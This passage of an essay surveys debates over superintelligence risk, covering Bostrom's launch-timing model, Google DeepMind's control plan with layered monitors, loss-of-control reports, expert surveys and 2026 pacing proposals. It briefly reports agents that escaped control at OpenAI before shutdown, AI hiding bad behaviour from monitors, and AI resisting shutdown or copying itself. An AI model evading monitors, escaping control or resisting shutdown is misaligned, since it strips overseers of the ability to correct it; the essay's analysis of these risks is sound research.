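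Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the view is correct or endorse it overall. He thinks it deserves some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where more plausible moral theories get more influence, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might live over the coming aeons. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

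The reader is right, and the difference has a large effect on the model. Another LessWrong reader tested what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked example, where the best wait for existing people is 9.5 years, that would allow a wait of about 20 years and reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 7%. So people who care even a little about what happens after them can reject Bostrom's timing without accepting the argument of *Astronomical Waste*.

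### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The simple model then treats two deals as equal. In one, everybody faces a 97% chance of dying together. In the other, 97% of people certainly die, and the remaining 3% each live 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 years, which is more than 40, so both are acceptable under the model. A LessWrong reader pointed out that almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, and that the first is arguably worse because it usually leaves no survivors to have children.

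Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include other things people care about. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

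The reader answered that the later models involve the same kind of trade at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk is still 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing and letting technology advance helps justify a government's decision not to interfere, but not a company's decision to launch the AI, because the company would be imposing the risk on everyone.

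### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, objected that ordinary people want things Bostrom's model doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and a world that doesn't end. He also thought the comparison with surgery left out the patient, who normally decides whether to have the operation. In the model, a planner who counts years of life decides for everybody.

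Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He had argued in the paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. He said that AI might help people understand the world better, and that a patient can use a calculation without letting it make the decision. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis he had put off.

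His answer about relatives is reasonable if each person mainly wants particular people to live longer. It doesn't cover a grandfather who would give up his own chance of a longer life so his family can continue, or someone without children who wants humanity to survive. One reader doubted that many people feel this way, given falling birth rates, but couples who have one child instead of three may still care very much whether that child has a future.

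The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Another reader feared that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might rule everyone else forever and keep them alive in misery. A longer life would then make things worse, and people would have good reason to delay superintelligence until they knew who would control it.

### Living longer without superintelligence

If medicine could defeat ageing by itself, people could wait for a safer AI without dying first. DaystarEld, a LessWrong writer, complained that Bostrom modelled the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is in the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom does say that it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

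Much smaller medical advances would also lengthen the wait. If better medicine halved the death rate in the worked example, from 1/40 to 1/80, the threshold would fall from 19% to about 10% and the wait would grow from 9.5 years to nearly 16. If ordinary medicine lowered the death rate as far as superintelligence could, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁ and the threshold would be zero, so people who valued all years equally would wait as long as any risk remained.

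Bostrom replied that longevity research would be a good way to buy time but has been slow so far. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, though he gives no probability, and he counts this possibility as another reason to pause late.

A reader also pointed out that the argument for launching a risky AI is an even better argument for cryonics. Someone who would accept a 3% chance of a very long life should accept the same chance from having their body frozen, which doesn't endanger anyone else. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone signs up. That is some evidence that most people want a very long life much less than the model assumes.

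### Häggström on consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means spreading a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström says Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and putting off considering future people until a time that may never come.

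The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom states his limits clearly, and even his title refers to "existing people". But in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on ignoring future generations. A politician is more likely to remember the analogy than the qualifications. When Kulveit raised a similar worry, Bostrom accepted that people might misuse the paper and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

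Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go a bit too far, because it would amount to a ban. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He suspects most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to a thousand. He offers no survey to support this, and the answers might vary a lot with age and health.

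A ban would also bind people who never agreed to it, including dying patients who would gladly take the chance. Häggström's majority rule would at least let them vote. A majority that refused could later change its mind, though too late for those who had died in the meantime, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

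## How these assumptions differ from mainstream AI safety

Bostrom and Häggström disagree about when, if ever, anyone should launch a superintelligence. Mainstream AI safety, meaning the safety work of AI companies, government institutes and academic machine-learning researchers, mostly deals with the narrower problem of how to stop the next few generations of AI from doing serious harm. Its researchers accept more of Yudkowsky's premises than their calmer tone suggests. They differ from him mainly on how suddenly AI will improve and how much people can learn by testing it.

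### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's research plan and the five assumptions behind it:

1. Companies will keep building AI in roughly the present way, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
2. AI will not stop at human ability.
3. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
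4. AI that automates research could speed up its own development in a runaway feedback loop.
5. Progress will be approximately continuous. General ability won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually.

Yudkowsky agrees that AI can exceed human ability and speed up its own development. But he doubts that its ability will grow continuously, an assumption on which most of Shah and colleagues' safety plan depends. If ability grows without large jumps, developers can test each system and correct mistakes before building the next. They can also put off work on some dangers until they see how the relevant abilities arise. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for an AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later research.

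Shah and colleagues call AI progress continuous if each increase in effort and computing power brings only a moderate gain in ability, however quickly those increases come. If AI did the work of a million extra researchers, a year might bring as much progress as a decade does now, and that progress could still be continuous. They accept that people might then have very little time to react, and would hand more of the safety research to AI. Their assumption is therefore weaker than Christiano's forecast about economic growth, and a takeoff lasting months wouldn't refute it.

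Their defence against a misaligned AI has two parts. Developers first try to train the AI to pursue the goals they intend. When people can't evaluate its work alone, developers might have two copies of the AI critique each other's answers for a human judge, then train the AI on the judge's verdicts. In case this training fails, they also take precautions as if the AI might be working against them. They limit what it can access, have a monitor that uses little compute check everything it does, and pass suspicious cases to a better monitor.

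This approach is close to Sandberg's layers of imperfect protection, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Monitoring might stop a misaligned AI from causing a disaster, but it can't make the AI do its best when people ask it to help align its successor. Their hope for superintelligence therefore depends on the training succeeding. They also warn that training an AI against a monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour, which Yudkowsky argues too.

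One danger they postponed is that an AI might work out new concepts while reasoning and change its goals as a result. In April 2025 they thought models were far from being able to work out new concepts. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the danger looks less remote and developers have good reason to look at it again.

### What governments and companies have adopted

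The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as one risk among many, alongside crime, cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs (Bengio 2026). It is the latest edition of a regular review of the evidence that the nations at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led this edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers. According to Inside Privacy, the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

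*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The agents that got loose at OpenAI in May wouldn't meet this definition, because people shut them down. The report calls the likelihood uncertain and the possible severity extreme, and attributes disagreement about the risk to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will use it.

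*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, graded the experiments on this risk and found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios. The review attributes this to immature testing methods and warns readers not to conclude that the risk is low. That warning is right, but it also means that the tests, which mainstream AI safety relies on more than anything else, can't yet show that the risk is low.

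Company safety frameworks turn this approach into rules. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff define a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm, test for it, and add security and restrictions if the model reaches it. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and said in November 2026 that it had met that threshold. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it. Shah and colleagues admit that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead.

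### Where the positions differ

| Question | Mainstream AI safety | Yudkowsky and Soares | More and Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | What the developer intends, within limits set by society | What humanity would want on reflection, but only much later | More: individual choice. Goertzel: values an AGI learns among people |
| Takeoff | Possibly very fast, but without large jumps | One critical attempt, whether or not progress is smooth | More: a surge. Goertzel: gradual until AGI clearly matches a clever human |
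| Long-run future | Mostly left open | Galaxies of flourishing descendants, or nothing of value | Long-lived people who become more than human |
| Evidence | Tests of existing systems | Arguments about any very capable agent, and the example of evolution | The history of technology, and experiments with early AGI |
| Remedy | Layers of safeguards while development continues | A worldwide halt, then cleverer humans | Build AGI, with legal liability (More) or open development (Goertzel) |

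Christiano's assumptions are much closer to the mainstream column than to Yudkowsky's, although he spends more time on worst cases than mainstream researchers do. Successionists don't fit in the mainstream column at all. Bengio's contributors would count a permanent loss of control as a severe harm even if the AI that took over were wise and happy.

Mainstream researchers largely avoid the question of which values should guide a superintelligence. Shah and colleagues want methods that could align a model with almost any target, so that governments can choose the target. This is a sensible division of labour for an assistant that checks with its user before doing anything irreversible. It would be much less adequate for a system powerful enough to determine the future by itself, the case Yudkowsky had in mind when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition.

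The disagreement over evidence partly reflects a difference in temperament. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a "philosophy" approach, which starts from the extreme case of very advanced ones. But the engineers don't reject theory altogether. Shah and colleagues point out that scientists on the Manhattan Project had to calculate whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because they couldn't find out by trying it. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is the same kind of problem, except that nobody knows how to do the calculation.

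### A porous border

Many of the same people work on both sides. Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory, is a core contributor to the Google DeepMind plan. The plan's lead author, Rohin Shah, has long argued with Yudkowsky's circle about alignment, and another author, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, once worked for Goertzel at Webmind. Christiano went from OpenAI and his own research centre to the US government's AI Safety Institute, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) records.

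Mainstream AI safety research also draws on ideas from rationalist and transhumanist writers. Shah and colleagues cite Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion, Bostrom on superintelligence, Drexler on AI services and Kulveit on gradual disempowerment. They classify gradual disempowerment as a "structural" risk, one that no single developer could prevent by fixing its own AI, and leave it out of their plan.

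Agreement between company researchers and rationalists about the danger is not confirmation from two independent groups. Company researchers who disagree with rationalists usually do so despite knowing the arguments. Neither point applies to the wider field of machine learning, where many people haven't heard the arguments.

### What surveys of experts show

The largest survey comes from AI Impacts, an organisation with rationalist roots. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

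Another group of respondents answered almost the same question, but only about cases where human inability to control AI caused that outcome, and their median was 10%. Since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, the second answer should have been no higher than the first. Wording mattered even more in the questions about timing. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2047, while the median date for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. These figures show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

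Lists of famous people's estimates are worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes its figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. They range from 0% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Christiano's figure is about 50%, which roughly matches his 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in any way but is more than twice his 22% for an AI takeover.

For the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a definition borrowed from MIRI's Rob Bensinger.

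| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
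| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

People often quote the 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned, but 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can want colleagues to think about a danger and still find the warnings exaggerated. But the overlap makes the 77% much weaker support for Yudkowsky than it looks.

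Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool without drives of its own that people can control and switch off, while others saw it as an agent that might resist. The first group knew less about AI safety. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of all respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition that well.

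Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. When Field had respondents read a short passage about AI, in some cases by a well-known worrier, their views hardly changed. One short reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the arguments would settle the dispute.

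The sample is also small and includes only about ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship that Field took part in. Respondents answered before 2026, when AI began to prove famous conjectures, so fewer of them might now call AGI too distant to worry about.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The worried participants were all experts on AI or catastrophic risk, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction on other subjects. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

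The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to even a top question like this to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the sceptics and the worried group. The groups were much closer on the broader, longer-term question of whether AI would have some severely bad effect on humanity within a thousand years, such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%.

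The sceptics saw some danger, but they mostly expected slower change and more time to respond. This suggests that the speed of takeoff matters more to the disagreement than orthogonality does. However, the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the participants' medians don't represent any wider population.

### Pacing, pausing and stopping

In 2026 the mainstream moved towards the rationalists on whether AI development should slow down. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

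*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) agreed in September that safety work needed time to catch up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI improving AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The limit on AI improving AI would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help build its successors.

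Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the main training run for its next models by at least six weeks and promising, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for capabilities research for 14 days. It is moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states mustn't build it first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a belief in "operational excellence" and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most problems with today's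 systems, but doesn't think they will be enough for superintelligence.

Eli Lifland (2026), one of the forecasters who wrote AI 2027, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 60–90 day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, mainly because research would continue in the meantime. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, from a model that depends heavily on its authors' assumptions about takeoff.

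Lifland and his colleagues support most of the proposed law, but think making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so a domestic slowdown can't provide that time. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

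Both sides have used driving to describe the dispute. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who says that "pause" means braking, while "pace" means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Eth's comparison makes sense if people can see where the danger starts, which Häggström's driver can't do in the fog.

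Rationalists are divided over Scott Alexander's case against companies stopping alone. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggests a middle course in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), in which a leading company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. Irving thinks this may be easier than a promise to stop if others do, because a company can define its own pause without judging whether its rivals have complied. The company would lose some of its lead, but much less than if it stopped for good.

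Some outsiders reject the idea that AI companies should police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but questions self-policing when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's call for binding law partly addresses this objection, but not the suspicion that a company will prefer laws it can easily obey.

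### Institutions as the brake

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think both camps pay too much attention to what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. An AI might discover drugs rapidly, for example, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and his co-authors say AI chief executives ignore such bottlenecks, as do many of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of AI's abilities.

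This is much the same argument More made in 1998 for expecting a surge. Their remedy is closer to Buterin's. They want to reform institutions so that people can test drugs faster without losing protection, and to make society more resilient. They see alignment as one defence among many.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a program can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. A program can check a proof, so the mathematical successes of 2026 don't refute their view. Faster progress at Anthropic might refute it, depending on how much of that progress came from AI doing research by itself.

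The argument about bottlenecks is strong for anything that needs a customer's trust or a regulator's permission. It is weaker against the danger that worries Yudkowsky, because an AI that took control wouldn't wait for permission. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, seems to allow for this. He defends treating AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about how likely that discontinuity is.

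### The "TESCREAL" critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, think the whole argument takes place inside one ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under an acronym. (Cosmism here is a belief in spreading through space and merging with technology, and longtermism makes the far future a moral priority.)

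Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism, rationalism and related movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and have kept some of its values, including a ranking of people by intelligence. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996 that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and apologised when the message resurfaced in 2023. Gebru and Torres say that the pursuit of a godlike AGI now serves the same eugenic vision, while its builders exploit workers, take people's data and concentrate power.

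James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the TESCREAL label works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out left-wing transhumanists. The movements it groups together also disagree about AI, since Yudkowsky would outlaw the advanced AI development that Verdon wants to accelerate. Defenders of enhancement add that the worst eugenic programmes sterilised people by force, whereas More wants individuals to choose for themselves.

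Gebru and Torres are right that the movements overlap in membership, as the history of the mailing lists confirms. But no one can tell from a movement's origins whether its claims about AI are true, and the hope of profit alone could explain the race to AGI. The charge of eugenics is stronger against particular proposals, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion of choosing embryos for intelligence. This is voluntary, but it still treats intelligence as something to breed for, and parents might feel pressure to do it if their neighbours did.

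In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to Vinge and the science fiction of the 1990s, in which machines either eliminate humans or make them gods. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion.

Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, but nobody can list all the jobs of a system meant to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres want companies to build AI for specific purposes instead. Yudkowsky, whom they oppose on almost everything else, also thinks that tests can't show an AGI to be safe and that nobody should build one now.

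### Campaigners who reject both AI and transhumanism

Other opponents of superintelligence object to transhumanism on principle. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed it, as did the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Bannon's programme has a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* (2023) attacks merging humans with machines as a war against humanity.

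These campaigners can support a halt alongside Yudkowsky and Soares without agreeing with them about what should come after it. Someone who thinks humans should stay as they are would not want the cleverer people or the safe superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. A coalition strong enough to win a ban on superintelligence might therefore also get embryo selection and brain implants banned, which would leave Yudkowsky and Soares without the cleverer researchers they expect to end the halt.
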